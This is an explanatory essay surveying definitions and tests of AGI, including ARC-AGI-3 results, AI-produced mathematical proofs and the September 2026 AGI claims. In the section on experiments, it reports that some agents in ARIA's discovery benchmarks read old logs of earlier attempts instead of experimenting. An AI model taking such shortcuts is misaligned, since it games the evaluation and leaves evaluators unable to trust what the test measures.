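The human sample allows a comparison with actual people, which the earlier definition lacks. Hendrycks and colleagues' "well-educated adult" is an idealised person who has mastered everything they test, not a typical graduate. A percentile shows where a system ranks among the people sampled, and the profile shows any faculty in which it is weak.

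The comparison can still be demanding if a system must beat the sample's median in all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would do so. Human abilities are correlated, so the true share must be higher, but most people would probably fail this test of general intelligence.

DeepMind's protocol also needs tests that did not exist when the framework appeared. Existing tests covered learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition least well, and Google offered $200,000 in prizes for designing evaluations of these five abilities. The paper profiles only hypothetical systems.

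Nobody appears to have published a score for a 2026 model on either framework. Hendrycks and colleagues' website lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, still uses the 2025 figures. In September 2026, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* compared GPT-6 Astra with a long list of proposed tests and found that nobody had evaluated the model directly on many of them. The 57% score describes a model more than a year old, and today's models may have a very different profile.

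### Universal intelligence

Both frameworks start from human abilities. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter instead wanted a definition that would apply to any machine, however unlike a person. After reviewing dozens of definitions by psychologists, they concluded in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can achieve goals in many different environments. They then expressed each part of that idea mathematically.

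In their model, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and it earns a reward for each correct guess. The agent isn't told whether the coins are fair, so doing well requires learning. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one. If they are biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

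The universal intelligence of an agent is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, which Legg and Hutter describe as a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- μ is an environment. The sum, Σ, runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment.
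- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a very short program can print it. A long random string has high complexity.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight given to the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts for 1/1,024 as much.
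- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the resulting score.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. For example, almost everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula also fits the four numbers and gives 58, but that answer would be wrong on an intelligence test.

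Deep Blue gets a very low score. It earns high rewards at chess, but chess is a complex enough environment to have little weight, and the program earns almost nothing in others. A crude learner that only records which actions have earned rewards will score higher, because it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Finding the shortest program that produces a given result requires ruling out all the shorter ones, but some of those run forever, and no general method can identify them. Legg and Hutter regard the formula as an ideal that practical tests can approximate. In *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), they suggest replacing K with a related measure that a computer can calculate.

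The formula also depends on the programming language used to measure complexity, as *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out. In a language with a one-word command for chess, chess would be a simple environment and Deep Blue would seem much more intelligent. Legg and Hutter reply that switching between reasonable languages changes K by only a small constant. But K is an exponent in the formula, so a difference of just 20 bits would change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* also objects that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less determine nearly the whole score, even though almost all environments are more complex.

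A more basic problem with using universal intelligence as a threshold for AGI is that Legg and Hutter don't know how well a person would score. They suspect that the human brain, which is specialised for processing information from the senses, might not do especially well compared with some learning algorithms.

### Learning from little experience

Chollet takes that specialisation as a reason to give up on a universal scale. People are good at finding a short route between points on a map, but worse than a very simple rule of thumb at finding the longest one. They can't picture four dimensions, and few can multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads. Human intelligence is broad but not universal, so *On the Measure of Intelligence* recommends measuring machines on the kinds of task people can do.

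Chollet also argues that skill is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it by building knowledge of the task into the system or by supplying unlimited training data. With enough examples, even a program that looks up the most similar past situation and copies the response could play any video game. OpenAI's system for the game Dota 2 beat top players after training on 45,000 years of play, but within days of getting access to it, ordinary players found ways to beat it reliably.

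Chollet therefore defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency". Leaving aside the averaging over tasks and possible courses of training, each task contributes:

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors measure how much of the solution the system already contained before it started learning. Experience measures how much relevant new information it received while learning. Generalisation difficulty, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how far a good solution to the final test differs from the simplest one that would have worked on the practice questions. If memorising the practice questions is enough to pass the test, the difficulty is zero and the task contributes nothing, however high the system scores.

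Suppose two systems both start with priors of 0.1 and reach a skill of 0.8 on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. One needs 0.1 units of experience to get there and the other needs 0.7. The faster learner scores 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ 0.2, or 2, and the slower one scores 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 0.5. By Chollet's measure, the faster learner is four times as intelligent on this task, even though both end up equally skilled.

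Chollet defines priors, experience and difficulty using Kolmogorov complexity (under another name), so nobody can calculate this formula exactly either. The formula is mainly useful as a guide to designing tests.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it accounts for the whole "sprawling intuitive notion". Ng's *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) goes further and counts a model with frozen weights as intelligent in a field if it consistently answers that field's problems correctly, even though it cannot learn. Legg and Hutter had raised the same difficulty by noting that a child may learn faster than an adult but makes more mistakes.

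People choose a surgeon for the skill they already have. Existing skill is likewise the better guide to what an AI system can do today, but speed of learning better predicts how it will cope with something nobody prepared it for. A definition of AGI can reasonably require both.

### ARC-AGI-3

Chollet turned the idea into a series of benchmarks, which the ARC Prize Foundation now runs. In the first two, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and basic notions of number and shape. They use no words or cultural symbols, because these would give an unfair advantage to a machine trained on most of the internet.

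By 2025 this protection was weakening. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's report on the third benchmark, describes how Google's Gemini 3 correctly used the earlier puzzles' colour code in its reasoning, although nobody had given it the code. The foundation took this as strong evidence that the model's training data contained many ARC puzzles.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of simple video games with no instructions. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours, has a few keys and an undo button, and can sometimes click on a cell. The player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and how to win, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. There are 25 public games for demonstration and 110 private ones, which are deliberately different.

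The score for each level depends on how many actions the player takes:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

The human figure is roughly the median number of actions among people who completed the level. An AI that takes twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. The foundation caps the credit for beating the human figure and gives later levels more weight. In a five-level game, the last level is worth a third of the total.

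When the foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, it means that some people can solve each one. Ten members of the public tried each game, and it qualified if at least two of them finished every level. The formula measures efficiency in moves. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that the benchmark sets no penalty for thinking, so a model can generate any amount of text between moves without lowering its score.

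At launch, the best frontier model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The foundation's report described highly efficient adaptation by machines, at least the kind that would produce major innovations, as "still well outside our reach". Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around it.

### One model and two scores

A test harness is the software that connects a model to a test and determines, among other things, what information from earlier turns remains available to the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The provider adapter uses OpenAI's memory features. It also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses the record when it gets too long.

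ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, which roughly determine how much the model thinks before acting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Each headline figure is thus the best of six in its column. The amount of effort made almost no difference with the adapter but a large difference with the standard harness, perhaps because that harness required the model to select what to record on every turn.

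The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the gap as a reason to distrust the higher figure. That distrust would be justified for some harnesses. Before launch, ARC Prize tested one that researchers had designed around a few of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6 from zero to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at zero on another, so the researchers' strategy accounted for much of the gain.

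The provider adapter, by contrast, does not supply a strategy for the games. It lets the model keep its earlier thoughts, as the human players could. The 99.9% score is therefore the better estimate of what Astra can do when used as its developer intends. The 62.7% score is more useful for comparing models from different companies under identical conditions. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness too, and now publishes both results.

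DeepMind's researchers also argue, in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, that evaluators should test the complete system, including built-in tools, partly because companies often don't disclose where the model ends and the rest begins. They admit the odd consequence that the same model counts as more intelligent when someone improves its harness.

Astra was efficient by the benchmark's own measure. With the adapter and maximum effort, it took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. It found instead that a frontier model usually plays about as efficiently as a person once it understands how a game works.

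People still cost far less. The 62.7% run cost about $26,000, or roughly $475 for each of the 55 private games in that part of the test. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

The result is harder to interpret under Chollet's full definition, because ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions taken inside a game, which are part of the experience in his formula, but does not measure what the system already knew. Astra may have learned a great deal from games and puzzles during training. Its human competitors had probably played video games too, but nobody has measured the prior knowledge of either. The score shows that Astra can master an unfamiliar game in very few moves, but not how much earlier training that ability required.

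ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it does not claim that Astra qualifies. Unlike most work, the games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and a definite way to win. People can also finish each one in about 20 minutes, so a player only needs to remember what it has learned until the game ends. A system could score close to 100% on ARC-AGI-3 and still score zero for long-term memory storage, where GPT-5 lost the most points.

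## New scientific knowledge as a test

The games in ARC-AGI-3 were new to Astra but not to the people who designed them. Some researchers think a general intelligence should also discover things that nobody knew. Human minds can do this, so a definition that covers every human mental ability has to include it. Discovery is also a cleaner test than an exam whose answers a model may have seen during training, because the model can't have memorised a proof that nobody had written.

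Still, a system can produce new scientific knowledge without having general intelligence. AlphaFold, which was built only to predict protein structures, has done so for about 200 million proteins. Conversely, most people never make a scientific discovery but are considered generally intelligent. Requiring discoveries makes sense only if AGI has to match the best human minds and not just typical ones.

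### From the Lovelace test to the 1911 test

In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, had no pretensions to "originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Alan Turing replied in 1950 by asking whether a machine could ever take us by surprise.

Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci, in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, turned Lovelace's remark into a test in 2001. They thought the Turing test encouraged programmers to build tricksters, and that the programmers themselves knew it. A system passes the Lovelace test if:

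- it produces some output, such as a story or an idea;
- it did so through processes it can repeat, and not through a hardware fault;
- its designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how it produced the output.

Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, reports the objection that no machine could pass the original Lovelace Test, because anyone able to build the system could explain its output given enough time. Language models make the third condition, that the developers cannot explain the output, even harder to apply. Their developers could in principle trace every calculation behind a sentence, but the trace would be billions of multiplications long and would explain very little. Whether a model passes therefore depends on what counts as an explanation. A model that passed could also fail later if researchers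 found a better way to study it, even though the model had not changed.

Riedl's replacement drops the condition. A human evaluator names a type of work and a set of constraints, and a referee rejects demands that would be unrealistic for an average person. One of his examples is a story in which aliens abduct a boy, and a girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat. The evaluator adds one constraint per round until the system fails. Its creativity score is the average number of rounds it passes across many evaluators. The work only has to be as good as an unskilled person's. In 2014, no story generator could pass. Today's chatbots write such stories easily, but the test doesn't require a system to discover anything.

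Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, sets a much higher standard. In a February conversation, the Indian Institute of Science's *FIRESIDE CHAT* (2026), he defined AGI as a system with all human cognitive capabilities. His test would be "training an AI system with a knowledge cutoff of say 1911" and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He thought AI was still a few years from passing.

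General relativity explains gravity as the curvature of space and time. The system could start from special relativity and the equivalence principle, the idea that someone in free fall feels no gravity, both of which Einstein had published by 1911. Astronomers also knew by then that Mercury's orbit drifted slightly from Newton's predictions. From these clues, the system would have to work out that spacetime is curved, and then find the equations that connect the curvature to matter.

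This test would be hard to run fairly, because a single editor's footnote about Einstein in the training data could spoil it. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model trained on historical text, and checks it and similar models with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. If a model has information about an event after its cutoff, its training data must include later text. The results were mostly consistent with the models' cutoffs, but the check can't rule out leaks, since a correct answer about an earlier event might come from a modern account of it.

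A failure would be ambiguous too. Far less text survives from before 1911 than is on the internet today, so a model limited to it might fail because it had too little to learn from. The examiners would also have to tell the system what to work on, and asking for a theory in which matter curves spacetime would give away most of the answer.

### Problems that people posed

Scientific work involves at least three abilities: solving a problem that someone has posed, posing a problem worth solving, and showing by experiment that something is true of the world. The evidence that AI systems have the first ability is by far the strongest, and most of it comes from mathematics in 2026.

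One example is the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. In a large square grid with unit spacing, almost every point has four others at distance one, giving about 2*n* pairs. In a finer grid, where the unit is √65 times the spacing, almost every point has 16 others at distance one, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². This gives about 8*n* pairs. Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that no arrangement could give many more pairs than the best grids. Specifically, he conjectured that for any fixed exponent above 1, such as 1.01, the number of pairs would be less than *n* raised to that exponent once *n* was large enough.

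In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved him wrong. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* describes the prompt as a straightforward query to a chatbot. Experts called the method "clever" and "elegant", and the magazine judged the proof to be the first by an AI that would probably have been published in mathematics' top journal if people had produced it alone.

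In October, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which computer scientists had based many other results. The hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, a list of conditions on *n* yes-or-no variables. Each condition offers three options, such as "A is yes, B is no or C is yes", and at least one must hold. The task is to determine whether any set of values meets every condition. Trying every set takes 2ⁿ attempts, so each extra variable doubles the work. The hypothesis was that even the best method would need a number of steps whose exponent grows in proportion to *n*.

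OpenAI's refutation came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explained that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The exponent can grow more slowly than *n*. If it grew like the square root of *n*, a puzzle with 10,000 variables would take about 2¹⁰⁰ steps instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. That could still be far too many to run, and whether P equals NP, which would require a much faster method still, remains an open question. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input.

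In December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The surface of a ball is a two-dimensional sphere, and mathematicians study similar spaces with more dimensions. Two spaces have the same topology if there is a continuous map from one to the other with a continuous inverse. They are smoothly the same only if some such map is also free of kinks in both directions. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) illustrates the difference with *y* = *x*³. The curve is smooth, but its inverse, the cube root, is vertical at zero and so has no finite slope there.

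According to the conjecture, any space with the topology of the four-dimensional sphere is also smoothly the same as it. To refute this, the model had to find a counterexample, called an exotic sphere, and prove that none of the infinitely many possible maps between the two is smooth both ways. Mathematicians do this with an invariant, a quantity that must agree for any two spaces that are smoothly the same. If it differs, no such map exists. The main paper uses an invariant derived from a theory called Khovanov homology, while the Lean proof uses a very different one, which counts objects called monopoles. The Lean proof establishes that an exotic sphere exists, and the accompanying papers argue that there are infinitely many.

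These successes are part of a wider wave of AI results. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 were resolved in six months during that wave. That was more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four. AI does not seem to rely more than people do on counterexamples, which may need more searching than insight. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human ones over the past decade.

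Success rates give a more modest picture. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines a batch of results that OpenAI released on 6 October. OpenAI had given a model about 4,000 open problems that specialists had failed to solve, and reported results on 372. It counted 63% of those as fully solved, which is roughly 230 problems, or 6% of those attempted. Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the 372. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

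Only some of these results are evidence of what a model can do alone, because people's part in the work varied a lot. For the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem more than fifty years old, Scientific American reported that OpenAI's researchers only had to tell GPT-5.6 Sol not to give up. Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, settled the Riemann hypothesis in November while working with internal Claude models. The science writer Konstantin Kakaes described how mathematicians at OpenAI directed 10,000 agents to settle the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations for fluid flow can break down.

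### Finding a good question

People posed all of these problems. In August, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) traced AI's greatest mathematical successes to questions Erdős had left behind. Choosing a question can be a larger contribution than answering it. Einstein's contemporaries had most of the same facts about light and gravity, but few thought gravity needed a new theory.

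Hassabis calls this ability "taste", a mixture of intuition and creativity, and considers it probably the hardest part of science for machines to imitate. He thinks a machine would have to acquire it by doing research, as graduate students do. Govindan Rangarajan, the institute's director, suggested in the same conversation that the usual training makes this harder, because reinforcement learning from human ratings pulls a model towards the average opinion, while good taste in problems is often eccentric. He would rather have a model learn from one master scientist, as an apprentice does.

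Solving problems can't be sharply separated from posing them, because a long proof depends on intermediate claims and somebody has to guess which ones are worth trying to prove. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite tricks, replacing a geometric space with an object from a different branch of mathematics, in two of OpenAI's October proofs. He called the solutions "deeply creative" and said that the two problems could not have been further apart. Using the trick in both meant, in effect, posing the question of whether an idea from one area would work in another.

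That is still some way from founding a field. Nobody has a good test for the larger ability, because a question's value becomes clear slowly, as other people build on it. Erdős's question about unit distances took 80 years to answer. So the case against today's models here rests more on a lack of evidence than on failed tests.

### Experiments and research work

A system can find and check a proof entirely on a computer. To discover a fact about nature, it has to guess what is true, choose a measurement that could show the guess is wrong, and get a person or machine to make that measurement.

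OpenAI tested part of this in November 2026. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, it reported that its general-purpose models had designed new proteins using reasoning and code. Researchers often design proteins to bind to a chosen target, as many drugs do. Laboratory tests of proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs found evidence of binding across five targets, although specialised biology models had helped supply sequences and pick candidates. About 11% of the designs bound, according to a UA.News summary of a report in Nature.

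An eleven per cent success rate is useful because a laboratory can test many designs and keep the ones that work. The designs were also new, so the model could not have copied the results. But laboratory tests established which proteins bound, and designing a protein to meet a stated goal is closer to solving a given problem than to discovering how nature works.

Simulated worlds allow a purer test because their designers can invent laws that appear in no textbook. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) splits physical discovery into four steps and tests models on each separately. In June, ARIA (2026), a British government research agency, described two benchmarks in which agents run experiments to find a simulator's hidden rules. In early runs, some agents found old logs and tried to read previous attempts instead of experimenting. This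 may have been sensible if the only goal was to find the answer, but it meant those runs could not measure how well the agents discover rules by experiment.

Most research consists of smaller jobs than discovering a law. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success depended heavily on the kind of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code that serves models to users. These figures are relevant to whether AI can speed up its own development, but they are weaker evidence about discovery. The researchers chose the questions themselves and decided which tasks to hand over, probably picking ones they expected an agent to manage.

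### The missing spark

Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, told Musser in September that he could have done everything Astra did, only more slowly. He thought it still lacked a creative spark.

Goertzel was judging one model, and the later results don't directly contradict him. As AGI Society pointed out, a more capable internal model produced the Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and verify it. But as a description of AI in general, his remark now looks wrong. Neither he nor anyone else had been able to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis. One mathematician said of OpenAI's October release, "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal" (The Straits Times, *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release*, 2026). Sheer computing power doesn't explain the results well, since Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly,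 that each cost between $100 and $1,000. AI systems have a creative spark, if that means finding an idea that the experts had missed.

A narrower version of the objection remains. In *LLMs can't jump*, published in January 2026, Google DeepMind researcher Zahavy argued that language models had mastered induction (finding patterns in data) and were rapidly mastering deduction (deriving consequences from premises), but had no mechanism for abduction (proposing a new explanation). His main example is general relativity, which Einstein could not have reached by finding patterns because he had very little data to suggest it. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) describes Zahavy's explanation, that Einstein drew on bodily experience when he imagined an observer in a falling lift, which a model that has only read about falling would lack.

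The mathematical results count against a simple form of this argument. Although checking a proof is deduction, finding one usually requires guessing which new object would help, because there are far too many possible steps to try. Sauer's trick was such a guess. But a mathematician knows the axioms in advance, while a physicist may have to replace them, and none of the results from 2026 shows a model doing so.

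Hassabis makes a similar distinction. He told Stanford's Jonathan Levin, in a conversation that McDowell (2026) published in June, that AlphaGo's unfamiliar strategies in 2016 were truly novel but that there were higher levels of creativity. In February he had complained that AI systems were inconsistent. They could win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and still fail on relatively simple problems posed in certain ways, which he said a true general intelligence should not do. The year's proofs do not show that such lapses have stopped, and none amounts to passing his 1911 test.

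People also disagree about what the proofs are worth if nobody understands them. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. He expected that mathematicians who absorbed the ideas in all 372 papers would do new things with them, some of them practical, so he wanted human understanding to stay central to mathematics. He acknowledged that people could also leave the understanding and the applications to AI. Because a theorem is true whether or not anyone understands its proof, this dispute is more about who benefits from new knowledge than about whether AI can produce it.

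Even a long run of failures in physics would not prove that an AI system is incapable of discovery. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) considers the possibility that there is no simple, testable theory left to find. It therefore recommends tests in invented worlds and historical tests like Hassabis's, where the examiners know that there is something to discover. If a system could find the laws of invented worlds but produced nothing comparable about ours, the reason might be the state of physics rather than a limitation of the system.

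## Whether any system has reached AGI, and whether the concept is sound

Two technology executives said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived or was arriving. Neither gave a definition or a test, so anyone checking their claims has to use someone else's definition.

### The claims of September 2026

At a press briefing for the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reporters asked Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, whether the model could mark the arrival of AGI. He said, "I think it might be about this model." Fried (2026) reported in *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra qualifies. When reporters asked whether the company was formally declaring AGI, Brockman answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual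 concept", according to an account quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

He was no more definite in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement. He said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". He added that he and his colleagues had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but it had not happened that way. His claim is partly a forecast of what people will come to think, which makes it hard to prove wrong.

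Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, put it more bluntly on 6 September. "AGI has arrived," he posted on X, congratulating OpenAI and noting that it had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. *Jensen Huang Declares “AGI Has Arrived”* (Duprey, 2026) reports that eleven days earlier he had told investors that AGI already existed "for many tasks" and that such milestones were "kind of senseless at this point". It is odd to speak of AGI "for many tasks", since "general" is supposed to mean that the ability is not limited to particular tasks.

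Huang had also announced AGI in March, on Lex Fridman's podcast. That time he offered a standard, the ability to create a company worth $1 billion, but Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, noted that the September post did not mention this standard. Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang does, because Nvidia sells the chips. He could still be right, but his claim deserves little weight without a test.

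Other people had made similar claims about much weaker models. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI alleged that GPT-4 was already a form of AGI, and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, suggested that some current models had reached a kind of AGI because Claude could program about as well as the company's best engineers (Fletcher and Khan, *Pathways to AGI*, 2026). But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

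### How Astra compares with the proposed tests

The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, published its comparison a week after Astra's release. The society concluded that no generally accepted test exists. For its table's entries on the Turing and Lovelace tests, it could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. It also warned against crediting Astra with other systems' achievements, such as finding the Navier–Stokes proof.

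Astra's best result on a test meant to measure generality is its score on ARC-AGI-3. When ARC Prize previewed the benchmark, it wrote of the gap between people and machines, "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI" (quoted by The Decoder at the time). Astra has now closed the gap, at least when it can keep its earlier reasoning, but ARC Prize still doesn't claim that it is AGI. These positions are consistent because failing at simple unfamiliar games would rule a system out, while succeeding at them leaves most of human intelligence untested. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales's AI institute, told Information Age he was very confident that someone would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't, though he gave no example.

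A broader test comes from a bet. In December 2024 Marcus and Brundage (Miles Brundage is a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI) listed ten tasks and agreed that doing eight of them would be strong evidence of generality. If AI systems can do eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. If not, Brundage gives $20,000. The tasks fall into three groups:

- **Ordinary adults:** follow a new film, laugh at the right moments and summarise it without inventing anything; answer searching questions about a new novel; write obituaries fit for the *New York Times* with no false claims; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours.
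- **Experts:** write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description.
- **The very best people:** write a Pulitzer-quality book; write an Oscar-quality screenplay; make a Nobel-quality scientific discovery; translate proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

The first two groups contain only six tasks, so a system needs at least two from the last group to reach eight. This is a much harder test than matching a well-educated adult, whom no one would expect to win an Oscar or a Nobel Prize. The rules allow some tailoring for each task, up to roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, but not ten completely separate systems.

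Nobody appears to have published a count of how many tasks Astra can do. In early 2025 Marcus predicted that no single system would manage more than four by the end of that year, according to *2025 in AI predictions*. The evidence is now strongest for translating proofs. AI systems produced computer-checked proofs of several major results in 2026, and Astra helped to formalise the Navier–Stokes proof, but the suggested standard for the bet is 20 successes on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. ARC-AGI-3 is decent evidence on video games, although its games are much smaller than most commercial ones. The mathematics of 2026 might satisfy the judges on discovery, if they decide that it shifted a paradigm and that people contributed little. The scores the AGI Society highlights for Astra come mostly from mathematics, programming and computer use, so they are little evidence of what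 it can do with films, novels or screenplays. Overall, there is good evidence for two or three tasks, well short of eight.

By the most permissive definition, AI systems reached AGI years ago. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig required only breadth, and Agüera y Arcas told Musser that there is no fixed limit to what people can ask of a language model. Nobody seriously denies that Astra is broad enough to meet this definition.

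The table applies the main definitions to the evidence available now.

| Definition | Best current evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Can attempt an open-ended range of tasks (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Language models since about 2023 | Met |
| Highly autonomous and better than people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Astra completes 41.4% of the office tasks in AutomationBench | Probably unmet, though "most" is undefined |
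| At least as good as the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks (Competent AGI, Morris and colleagues) | Astra is far above that level in mathematics, but office benchmarks lack a human percentile | Undecidable until someone specifies the tasks and the share |
| As broad and proficient as a well-educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025 | Unmet when last measured |
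| Can achieve goals across all computable environments (Legg and Hutter) | Nobody can calculate the score | Undecidable, and it sets no threshold |
| Can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently (ARC Prize) | Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 | Not shown beyond these games |
| Can do eight of ten set tasks (Marcus and Brundage) | Good evidence for two or three | Not shown |
| Can create a $1 billion company (Huang, in March) | No reported case | Unmet |
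| Could derive general relativity from what people knew in 1911 (Hassabis) | No reported success | Unmet |

Whether a system counts as AGI under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition depends heavily on memory, where GPT-5 scored zero. Brockman told Stratechery that it is a mere detail whether a system stores memories in its weights or writes them in a scratchpad, and that scratchpads had worked unreasonably well. If evaluators accepted scratchpads as memory, today's agents might earn many of the missing points, but they would still have to be tested.

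Some researchers reject this way of settling the matter. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet, and would learn more than a person does from far less reading. Like Chollet's definition, this standard is about learning efficiently, but Bach sets it above the human level.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus responded to four researchers who had argued in *Nature* that AI already had human-level intelligence. They object that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. Trained pigeons can pick out photographs with people in them, including photographs they have never seen, but nobody concludes from this that pigeons reason abstractly. The comparison works against a system that has passed one kind of test, but it is weaker against one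 that does well on hundreds of unrelated tests, because each further success makes it less likely that the system is relying on a trick.

Their evidence about news sources is more persuasive. When people and language models rated the reliability of various outlets, their ratings often matched. But where the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment, while the models answered confidently. A system that can't detect when it is guessing will do worse on real work than its test scores suggest. But events in 2026 have contradicted their view that AI's mathematical successes mostly recombined existing techniques on obscure problems.

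The economist Basil Halperin looks for signs of AGI in the bond market. If investors expected AI to raise economic growth sharply, he told Roytburg, real interest rates should rise by about one percentage point for each extra point of growth. Forecasts of 10% growth would then imply real rates near 10%, and actual rates are far below that. But rates reflect what investors expect, and investors could be wrong. They might also believe that AGI exists but that companies will take decades to make full use of it. Halperin also gives an example from his own use of AI. He asked GPT-5.6, an earlier model than Astra, to move his old playlists to Spotify, and it succeeded after he spent three hours supervising it.

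### Whether "human-level" means anything

It is hard to choose among definitions of AGI. A more radical objection is that the concept itself is defective, and that no amount of testing could show that a system is AGI.

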